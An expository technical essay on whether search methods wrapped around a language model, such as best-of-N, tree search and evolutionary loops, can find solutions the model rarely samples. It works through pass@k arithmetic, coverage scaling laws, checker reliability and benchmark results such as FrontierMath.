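# Whether search over language-model proposals can find solutions the model rarely samples

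## What counts as a solution the model rarely samples?

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. When a user asks it a question once, it draws one continuation according to those probabilities. Engineers can also wrap the model in a search, which draws many candidate answers or next steps, scores them and keeps the best. The model is then the *proposer*, and the *budget* is the number of samples, steps, tokens or dollars the search may use. Researchers use such searches to write software, prove theorems and improve algorithms, but they disagree about whether search only picks among answers the model would have given anyway or finds answers the model would almost never give in a single try. How much these views differ depends on what "almost never" means.

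### From tokens to whole answers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model generates the next token. The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A matrix turns the hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, giving positive probabilities that add up to one. The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

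The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write as

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

The same rule holds for larger units. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) multiplies the token probabilities within a reasoning step to get the step's probability, and multiplies the step probabilities to get the path's. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each give a path with a probability of about 0.35. If one of the ten has a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead, the path's probability drops to about 1 in 2,600. A *hard step* is one like this, where the proposer almost never generates the right continuation, and a single hard step is enough to make an otherwise easy solution rare.

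A problem usually has many correct answers, and the same proof can be worded in a thousand ways. If each wording has a probability of one in a million, the model still produces the proof about once in a thousand tries. Search therefore depends on the total probability of all correct answers. This is the *one-shot probability* p, the chance that a single sample from the proposer, given only the problem, is a correct solution. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines p this way and includes the sampling settings in the definition, because changing them changes p for the same network.

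### Temperature and truncation

The most common setting is the temperature t. The program divides every logit by t before it applies the softmax, so a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the unlikely one falls to about 1 in 9,800 at t = 0.5 and rises to about 1 in 11 at t = 2. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports the effect of temperature on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one try and 0.8 when it had a hundred. The higher temperature helps with a hundred tries because it makes them more varied, and only one has to be right.

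Temperature changes how likely each token is without removing any, while truncation removes some tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.9. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes both with one formula, in which the program rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens to add up to one and gives every other token a probability of zero. Top-k sampling with k = 1 keeps only the most probable token, which makes it the same as greedy decoding.

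Engineers truncate to keep the text coherent. Holtzman and colleagues found that plain sampling from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, drifted into gibberish, and they blamed the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. But the tail also contains good tokens. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often the next token in human-written text fell outside the set that truncation would have kept. Averaged over five open models, top-k sampling excluded 18% of the writers' tokens at k = 10 and about 8% at k = 50. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 also excluded about 8%.

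Those figures are for single tokens in fiction, news and encyclopedia articles, so they don't carry over directly to solutions. Truncation makes a solution impossible to sample only if it blocks every way of writing it. If it removes `tally` as a variable name, for example, the model can still write the same program using `count`. Truncation is more likely to rule out a solution that depends on one unusual step with no common substitute.

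Outsiders often cannot tell which rule applies. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that a software library's default settings can truncate more than the user asked for. Some current commercial models don't let users change sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 5 returns an error if it sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, quotes a similar error message about temperature.

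### Three meanings of "new"

Disputes about search often run together three different claims that an answer is new.

An answer may be impossible to sample under the sampling rule. Truncation gives some texts a probability of exactly zero, so no number of samples will produce them. Without truncation, any text within the length limit can be sampled because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a softmax over finite logits gives every token a positive probability. This has little practical value, since the probability of a given text may be too small for it to appear in any realistic number of samples.

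An answer may instead be possible but too rare to expect within the sampling budget. Wu and colleagues describe many correct completions as "effectively invisible" under finite sampling because the model gives them so little probability. Whether an answer is new in this sense depends on the budget as much as on the model. A solution that turns up once in 10,000 samples on average is unlikely to appear in 100 samples but should appear about 100 times in a million.

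The answer may also be unknown to people. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) defines discovery problems as those that need ideas beyond "all existing knowledge of humanity". *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports an example, an arrangement of circles packed more tightly than any found by published methods.

A solution that a model rarely samples is not necessarily new to people. One of the test problems of Chen and colleagues asks for a function that undoes a simple scrambling, in which another function has rotated the characters of a string in groups of three. Any working programmer could write it, yet a single sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex passed the tests with a probability of only 0.005. Conversely, a model might produce a record-breaking solution once in fifty samples, if nobody had thought to ask it before. A search that breaks a record therefore doesn't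 establish how rarely the underlying model samples the winning solution.

From here on, a solution the model rarely samples is one that the sampling rule allows but that is so improbable on each sample that it is unlikely to appear within the sampling budget.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose the samples are independent and each is correct with probability p. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

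pass(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the probability p that a single sample is a solution is 1 in 10,000, a hundred samples have about a 1% chance of including one. Ten thousand samples have a 63% chance, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes 3/p samples.

| One-shot probability p | Chance of a success in 100 samples | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 95% chance |
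|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | over 99.99% | 4 | 17 |
| 0.005 | 39% | 139 | 598 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 6,900 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | about 690,000 | about 3 million |

The top two values of p belong to real problems from the Codex test set, the lower of them being the unscrambling function.

The formula also limits what we can infer about p from failed samples. If 10,000 samples all fail, p could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Failures alone therefore never show that a solution is impossible for a model, only that it is probably rarer than some bound.

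Published figures are averages over the problems in a test set. *Pass@k* is the average probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct, and *coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues draw n ≥ k samples per problem, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one. Putting the observed success rate into the formula for pass(k) instead gives an estimate that is too low on average, because pass(k) is concave in p. How coverage grows with more samples has to be measured.

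### Search methods and what they score

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A search also has to recognise the correct answer, and it can use two kinds of evaluator. An *outcome checker* evaluates a finished answer. For example, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a test suite runs a program. A *step scorer*, also called a process verifier, process reward model or value model, rates how promising an unfinished answer is. Outcome checkers can be almost completely reliable, though a test suite may pass a wrong program, while step scores are guesses. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) surveyed a range of searches over reasoning steps and found that whenever they estimated the promise of a partial answer, the estimate came from a learned model, often the language model itself, and never from an explicit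 model of the problem.

The simplest search is *best-of-N*, which draws N whole answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score. How well it works depends heavily on how the answers are scored. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from a further-trained version of Codex that solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model raised this to 44.5%, and choosing one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%. For tasks without such a checker, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, in *Monkey Business*, tried majority voting and learned reward models on mathematics problems. The accuracy of these methods stopped improving before 100 samples, well below what a perfect judge would have achieved with the same samples.

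Unlike best-of-N, which selects among finished answers, the other methods intervene while an answer is still being written. *Likelihood beam search* keeps, at each step, the few partial answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. It is poorly suited to finding rare solutions because it discards improbable beginnings. *Scored beam search* keeps the few partial answers that a step scorer rates highest, so an improbable beginning can survive if it scores well. Sharon notes that neither method can return to a partial answer it has dropped, even if that answer could have led to the best solution.

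*Tree search* branches from partial answers, chooses which branches to extend, and can return to branches it left earlier. Depth-first search follows one path until it looks unlikely to succeed, then backs up. Monte Carlo tree search runs a path to its end and uses the result to update the estimates of the steps that led there. The number of possible next steps grows exponentially with the length of a step, so tree search samples only a handful from the proposer. Pendurkar and Sharon prove an upper bound on how many partial answers their tree search expands before it reaches an end point, but the bound covers only end points in the part of the tree that the model sampled. If the model never samples a hard step, the search can't find that step by choosing branches differently.

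An *evolutionary loop* puts earlier scored solutions into the prompt and asks the model to improve them. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* describes a simple version, which repeatedly samples edits to the best verified solution so far and leaves out the archives and diversity rules of more elaborate systems. As the loop runs, the prompt changes, so the chance that the next sample succeeds also changes, unlike in best-of-N, where every sample answers the same prompt and has the same p.

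### What one sample contains

A reasoning model writes out a long train of thought before it answers, and within a single sample it may try an approach, find a mistake and start over. This thinking is on by default in Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic advises users to delete instructions to double-check from their prompts because the model already verifies its own work. *TSLM* (2026) trains a model to write out a branching tree of alternatives, so that the search takes place inside the generated text.

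The one-shot probability therefore depends on the network, the prompt, the sampling rule and the amount of thinking allowed. Allowing more thinking may make a rare solution common. Two experiments that both report "one sample" may have used very different numbers of tokens to produce it. A search that beats one sample from a model without reasoning may add little to a model that already backtracks as it reasons.

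### The two positions

Some argue that search only reweights the model's distribution, because the model proposes every piece of the final answer. In both best-of-N and tree search, an answer with probability zero stays at zero, and only the relative probabilities of the others change. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) gives the standard mathematical account. If one maximises the expected score minus a penalty for straying from the model's distribution, the optimal distribution multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its score and rescales the total to one. The result favours high-scoring answers but still depends on how likely the model found them. *TSLM* similarly criticises plain repeated sampling because a larger k "simply draws more independent samples from the same learned distribution". Reinforcement learning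 researchers have a similar debate over whether such training teaches a model anything or only makes its existing successes more reliable.

Those who say that search reaches further than sampling point out that the number of samples is limited. A set of a hundred samples will miss a solution with p = 1 in 10,000 about 99 times in 100. If a search using the same number of samples finds that solution half the time, it has made the solution 5,000 times as likely as it is in a single sample. This ratio is the *reweighting factor*, and the change is large even though it is correct to call it "only" reweighting. They can add that a checker supplies facts the model did not have, such as whether a program runs, and that an evolutionary loop feeds those facts back, so that later samples come from a distribution the original prompt would never have produced. Opponents reply that the network stays the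 same throughout. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* argues that prompts containing earlier attempts can help a frozen model improve on them but cannot improve the model itself, and it proposes continuing to train the model during the search.

These views are largely compatible. The first camp is right that selection can't produce what the proposer never generates, and the second is right that a large enough factor makes a practically impossible result routine. They conflict over how many samples a search should need. With a reliable checker, about 6,900 repeated samples already give an even chance of finding a 1-in-10,000 solution, so a cleverer search that needs as many is no better than brute force. If it needs only a hundred, it has found a solution that a hundred plain samples would almost always miss.

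## How far does repeated sampling alone reach?

The simplest search asks the model the same question repeatedly, and any more complex method has to beat it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested this approach on five sets of problems. GSM8K and the harder MATH contain mathematics word problems. MiniF2F-MATH requires proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. CodeContests consists of competitive programming problems with test cases. SWE-bench Lite consists of real issues from software projects, which the model has to fix so that the project's own tests pass. On the first four sets, the researchers drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models. On SWE-bench Lite, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, 250 attempts per issue, each a whole exchange between the model and a program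 for browsing and editing code.

Coverage rose on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. Some of the weakest models gained the most. When the number of samples increased from one to 10,000, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

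Sampling a weaker model several times could also cost less than sampling a stronger one once. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 and solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%. When Brown and colleagues gave the two Llama models equal amounts of computation, the smaller one had higher coverage on the three mathematics sets, but the larger one almost always did better on CodeContests.

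The researchers found that most of their curves follow the formula

coverage ≈ exp(a · k^(−b)),

where k is the number of samples, a is a negative constant and b a positive one. MiniF2F-MATH strays from it visibly. The formula tends to 100% as k grows, so anyone who extrapolates it assumes that the model will eventually solve every problem. Later studies explained why the curves have this shape, and found harder benchmarks on which they flatten.

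### Why the average improves slowly

If each sample solves a given problem with probability p, the chance that k samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. On the same data, however, the average over problems improves only as a power law, which is far slower. They traced the difference to the spread of p across the problems. Easy problems are solved within a few samples, and further improvement in the average then depends on problems with a very small p.

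For example, suppose the values of p on a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share of problems still unsolved after k samples is then the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1).

| Samples per problem | Share of all problems still unsolved | Average p of the unsolved problems | Chance that a problem with p = 0.1 is still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 90% |
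| 10 | 9% | 8% | 35% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | practically zero |

Taking ten times as many samples cuts the number of unsolved problems to about a tenth, even though the chance that any individual problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with the number of samples. This is because the problems still unsolved after 100 samples are ones the model solves about once in a hundred tries, as the third column shows.

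Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C · p^(b−1), then for large k the negative logarithm of the average success rate behaves like C · Γ(b) · k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(b) is constant for fixed b. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies that kind of density near zero. In the example the density is flat, so b = 1. When b is below 1, the problems are concentrated near p = 0 and the average success rate rises more slowly with k.

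In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted the curves of Brown and colleagues with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, and found an exponent of about 0.35. With that exponent, taking ten times as many samples reduces the share of problems still unsolved to about 45% of what it was, and halving that share takes about seven times as many samples.

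The exponent depends on the benchmark as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because people who build benchmarks choose problems of varying difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to data with a striking pattern.

Levi also shows that formulas with different assumptions can fit the same data. His first formula multiplies the whole curve by a ceiling, the highest coverage the model can ever reach, which Brown and colleagues' formula lacks. His second assumes that every problem is equally hard but later tries repeat earlier ones, so that k tries count as only 1 + 2^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ) independent ones. With κ = 0.5, for example, 10,000 tries would count as about 199. This second formula approximates the curves well at large k, but Levi offers it only as an effective description. Repetition can't literally be the cause, because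 Brown and colleagues drew their samples independently.

A smooth average curve doesn't show whether the model can solve a particular unsolved problem. If a benchmark has 1,000 problems, and the chance of solving each with one sample is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten will remain unsolved after 99 samples each. Replacing one of the 1,000 with a problem the model cannot solve at all raises that number to about eleven. Chance alone moves the count by about three, so the curve doesn't reveal whether the benchmark includes an impossible problem, or which problem it is.

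### Predicting beyond the samples drawn

Researchers can use the estimator of Chen and colleagues to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds, for any k up to the number of samples n. It is unbiased because it replaces (1 − p)^k, the unknown chance that k new samples all fail, with the chance of drawing k failures without replacement from the n samples. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the samples must be independent draws and that n must be reasonably large relative to k.

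The second condition matters most for rare solutions. If one sample out of 100 is correct, the estimate is 1% for pass@1, 10% for pass@10 and 100% for pass@100. If that sample had failed, all three estimates would be zero. For a problem with p = 1%, the estimate of pass@100 from 100 samples is either 0% or 100%, with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points. Averaging over many problems reduces this noise, but the estimate for any single hard problem remains unreliable.

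For k above n the estimator is undefined, so any success rate reported there is a forecast. The usual method plots the logarithm of the success rate against the logarithm of k and extends a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify several problems with this method. The points on the plot all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The data may not follow a power law at all, or may follow one only at values of k beyond those measured. In their tests, the extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

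Their alternative fits a beta distribution of p to the counts of successes and failures, then computes pass@k from that distribution. They also use more of the sampling budget on the hardest problems, since the difference between p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 hardly affects pass@k at large k. To test the method, they fitted the distribution to a small fraction of 10,000 attempts per problem. Its predictions were closer to the values measured on the full data sets than those of earlier methods. They could not check success rates below about 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that p stays fixed across attempts, so it doesn't apply to searches that show the model its earlier attempts.

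*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p, the model's success rate on each problem. These moments are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Pass@k for k above n depends on higher moments, so the data only narrow it to a range, however many problems the benchmark has. For example, if one sample per problem gives an average success rate of 50%, pass@10 could be 99.9%, if p is 0.5 on every problem, or 50%, if the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Fitting a beta distribution gives a single figure within the range only by assuming the distribution's shape, so a better fit does not remove the uncertainty.

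*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) improves the forecasts for small k by accounting for samples that run out of tokens before they reach an answer. Over 60 combinations of token budget and k, its predictions of the average pass@k were off by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.064 for a version that ignores the effects of tokens. Its main comparison uses ten samples, far fewer than it would take to find the rare solutions at issue here.

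Another approach is to estimate tiny probabilities without waiting for the event to happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts a technique that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, and applies it to the network's internal values rather than its text. The method often beat the strongest existing one, though not when the measure penalised over- and underestimates differently, and it was tested only on small models. If it worked on large ones, it could help distinguish a problem with p = 1 in a million from one with p = 0.

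### Lucky guesses and weak tests

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample's final answer is right, even by luck. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026) therefore excludes pure multiple-choice tests when it compares a trained model with its base model at up to 128 samples.

It keeps AIME, an American mathematics competition, even though every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 128 samples, blind guessing would find the answer only 12% of the time, but a model that could narrow the answer to 50 plausible values without solving the problem would find it 92% of the time. With 10,000 samples, even blind guessing almost always succeeds, so AIME coverage at that scale doesn't show that a model can solve the problems unless someone reads the reasoning.

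*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric that rates the risk from guessing as minimal if a guesser, even one with some information, would pass less than about 10% of the time. That threshold suits a single attempt. A guesser with a 5% pass rate would succeed at least once in 100 samples 99% of the time, so a benchmark that is sound at pass@1 can be useless at pass@100.

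Brown and colleagues examined 105 correct answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of those on problems the model rarely solved. Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation for that model's results on GSM8K, but this check does not cover Pythia-160M. That model reached 57% on MATH, yet no Pythia model up to 12 billion parameters solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia saw less code in training, which may be the whole explanation. But lucky answers on MATH would produce the same contrast, because CodeContests programs are too long to guess.

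With programs the danger lies in the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, consider a search that samples until a program passes. If a wrong program can pass, further sampling does nothing to lower the chance that the accepted program is wrong, which puts a ceiling on accuracy at any budget. The arithmetic is worst for rare solutions. Suppose correct programs always pass and a wrong one passes with probability f. The share of accepted programs that are correct is then

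p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

If 1 in 10,000 sampled programs is correct and 1 in 1,000 wrong programs passes the tests, only about 9% of the programs that pass are correct. Measured coverage, the chance that at least one program passes, would still reach 96% within 3,000 samples. A test suite that is good enough for a model that is right half the time can therefore be too weak to identify solutions the model rarely samples. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs that pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

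According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a stronger model's wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often than a weaker model's, so engineers should remeasure a checker's error rate whenever they change the model. A stronger model can still be the better choice because it produces fewer wrong outputs.

Checks can also reject correct solutions. Of 122 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues examined, 35 came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests, often because the tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results when rerun on the same program. Among the sampled GSM8K problems, there was only one where Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the answer key in 10,000 samples, and the key for that problem was wrong.

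### Where the curves flatten

*Large Language Monkeys* reported that the share of problems solved kept rising up to the largest number of samples tried. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) drew up to 13,312 samples and found that the gains stopped before that point. Sampling at several temperatures then solved more problems and raised the score by 6.67%, because the model solves some problems reasonably often at one temperature and almost never at another. Other problems stayed unsolved at every temperature. The plateau was therefore partly due to sampling at one temperature, and more samples at that temperature would not have solved the additional problems.

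The most informative case is FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a guess is very unlikely to be right. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the benchmark's first three tiers.

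| Runs | Share solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less coverage than the doubling before it, so coverage grew more slowly than the logarithm of the number of runs. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5's coverage would never exceed 50%. As a check, it drew ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. None of the 1,000 runs succeeded.

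That result rules out there being many problems with a p of several percent, but it is weak evidence about rarer solutions. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Its p is 1 in 1,024, and it takes 709 samples to have an even chance of solving it. If all ten problems had been like that, there would still have been about a 38% chance of all 1,000 runs failing, even though Epoch AI would count such problems as within reach.

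Using different models helped more than rerunning the same one. When Epoch AI pooled all its runs, from several models and companies, the share of problems solved at least once rose to 57%. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other runs had solved. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only system in the pool that could search the web, and some problems depend on obscure published results. Epoch AI then estimated, admitting some guesswork, that running all these systems an unlimited number of times would solve less than 70% of the problems.

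New models scored far higher than that in 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in a single run and 17% over two. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a corrected version of the tier by June 2026. A model that scores this high on the hardest tier very probably exceeds 70% on the easier ones. Epoch AI's estimate concerned the models of 2025, so the newer scores don't refute it. It is still unknown whether GPT-5 itself would have passed 50% after thousands of runs.

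According to Digital Applied's post, an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, whereas Epoch AI had allowed for 10% when it estimated its ceiling. Some of the flattening in 2025 may therefore have come from faulty problems that no number of samples could solve, like the one in GSM8K. But the errors are too few to explain the whole advance. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems were also faulty, and GPT-5 Pro had solved every one of them once it was corrected, GPT-5 Pro's single-run score would have reached only about 55%.

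### Repeated attempts on open problems

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so it is practically impossible to pass through a lucky guess or a weak test.

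Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports an official run in which five models had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems. The total cost was more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

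| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| the other 63 | 0 of 172 | |

Astra solves the two problems from the official run every time. It failed at least once on each of the three additional problems, so repetition may have helped there. But every success on those three cost more than $300 and would have hit the official limit before finishing, so the larger budget per attempt was essential. We can't tell from Epoch AI's figures how much the repetition added.

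The failures are little evidence of whether more attempts would solve the remaining problems. Most of the unsolved problems had two to five attempts, and three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. The typical rate can't be that high, since all 172 attempts failed, but many of these problems could have a success rate of a few percent. Finding out would take dozens of attempts on each problem, which would cost millions of dollars at these prices.

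These attempts also differ from the samples that Brown and colleagues drew for their mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a single attempt in which the model runs programs, consults an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, hands tasks to copies of itself, keeps notes and submits proofs to the checker until one passes or the budget runs out. One attempt is already a search with feedback, so its success rate is not the probability p that one plain sample succeeds. The formula for independent tries still applies to whole attempts if the set-up stays the same, but the set-up changed in Epoch AI's additional attempts.

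By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI doesn't list how many attempts each solution took, so we can't separate the effect of a stronger model from the effect of a larger budget.

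## Does search only reweight the model's distribution?

A search that outputs only what its proposer generates from the original prompt cannot produce a text that the sampling rule forbids, no matter how clever the search is or how many samples it draws. In this formal sense, search only reweights the model's distribution. How much this limits search in practice depends on how large the reweighting factor can get, where the factor is how many times more likely the search is to output a given answer than a single sample is.

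### The limit on best-of-N

Let P(y) be the probability that one sample from the proposer is the text y, and S(y) the probability that the search outputs y. Best-of-N can output y only if at least one of its N samples is y. The chance that at least one of N events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

S(y) ≤ N · P(y).

This limit holds however the search picks among its samples, so even a perfect checker cannot beat it. It also applies to all correct answers taken together. If a single sample is correct with probability p, best-of-N outputs a correct answer with probability at most N · p. A perfect checker comes close to this limit when solutions are rare. If p is 1 in 10,000, for example, drawing 100 samples makes a correct output 99.5 times as likely.

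Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution for the case where no two texts have the same score:

S(y) = F(y)^N − G(y)^N,

where F(y) is the chance that a sample scores no higher than y, and G(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The formula also shows how strongly best-of-N suppresses mediocre answers. With N = 100, an improbable text that scores better than 90% of samples becomes about 340 times less likely than it is in a single sample.

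Researchers usually measure the overall change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average natural logarithm of the reweighting factor S(y)/P(y) over the search's outputs. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-N this divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which many earlier papers had given as its exact value. For N = 100 this bound is about 3.6, so the geometric mean of the factor is at most about 37, compared with a maximum of 100.

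Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples N the search draws, it can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, but the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when every output is improbable and N is moderate. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.02 for N = 100.

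### Tilted distributions

Some methods start from the distribution they want and then look for a way to sample from it. A *tilted distribution* multiplies the model's probability by a function of the score and rescales the total to one:

T(y) = P(y) · w(y) / Z,

where w(y) is never negative and Z is the sum of P(y) · w(y) over all texts. Beirami and colleagues use w(y) = exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the score and β is a positive number. This is the exponential reweighting described earlier, with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the model. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, allow any non-negative w. If w is 1 for texts that pass a check and 0 for the rest, the tilted distribution is the model's own distribution restricted to texts that pass.

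Tilting can make a very rare solution nearly certain. Suppose correct answers score 1, all others score 0, and p is 1 in 10,000. At β = 1, the tilted distribution gives correct answers a total probability of about 1 in 3,700. At β = 0.1 it gives them 69%, and at β = 0.05 more than 99.99%.

Any distribution over texts that the model can generate is a reweighting of the model's distribution, because the weight w(y) on each text y can be set to whatever ratio is needed. Without truncation, even a program that always printed a correct proof of some open conjecture would be "only reweighting" the model. We therefore learn little about what search can find by calling it a reweighting, unless we also limit w(y), and such limits come from the search budget.

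### Choosing at every step

The N-fold limit is tight for whole answers but much looser for a search that chooses step by step. Suppose a search builds an answer in H steps, and at each step it draws m candidates, keeps one and continues from there. By the same argument as before, the search keeps any particular step with at most m times the probability that the proposer gives it. Multiplying over all the steps gives

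S(y) ≤ m^H · P(y).

With m = 8 proposals at each of H = 10 steps, search can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most 8^10, or about 1.07 billion. It draws 80 step proposals, about as much text as eight whole answers, yet best-of-8 can raise a probability only eightfold. Rohatgi and colleagues similarly point out that a tilted distribution that at most doubles the probability of each step can still multiply the probability of a whole text by 2^H, which is why choosing step by step can take exponentially less computation than sampling whole texts.

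The m^H limit also applies to scored beam search and tree search if they draw at most m continuations of any one partial answer. A full tree with m branches at each of H levels has m^H finished answers, each with the same distribution as an ordinary sample, so the chance that y is among them is at most m^H · P(y). The search can only output an answer from that tree, so its chance of outputting y has the same limit.

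How close a search gets to the limit depends on which steps are improbable. The table assumes one correct path of ten steps and a step scorer that always recognises the right step when it is among the eight candidates.

| Probability of the right step | One-shot probability | Chance of success with best-of-8 | Chance with 8 candidates per step | Reweighting factor of the stepwise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
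| 1/2 at every step | 1 in 1,024 | 0.8% | 96% | 985 |
| 1/8 at every step | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1 in 134 million | 1.5% | 16 million |
| 1/100 at every step | 1 in 10^20 | practically zero | 1 in 130 billion | 760 million |
| 0.9 at nine steps, 1/1,000 at one | about 1 in 2,600 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 21 |

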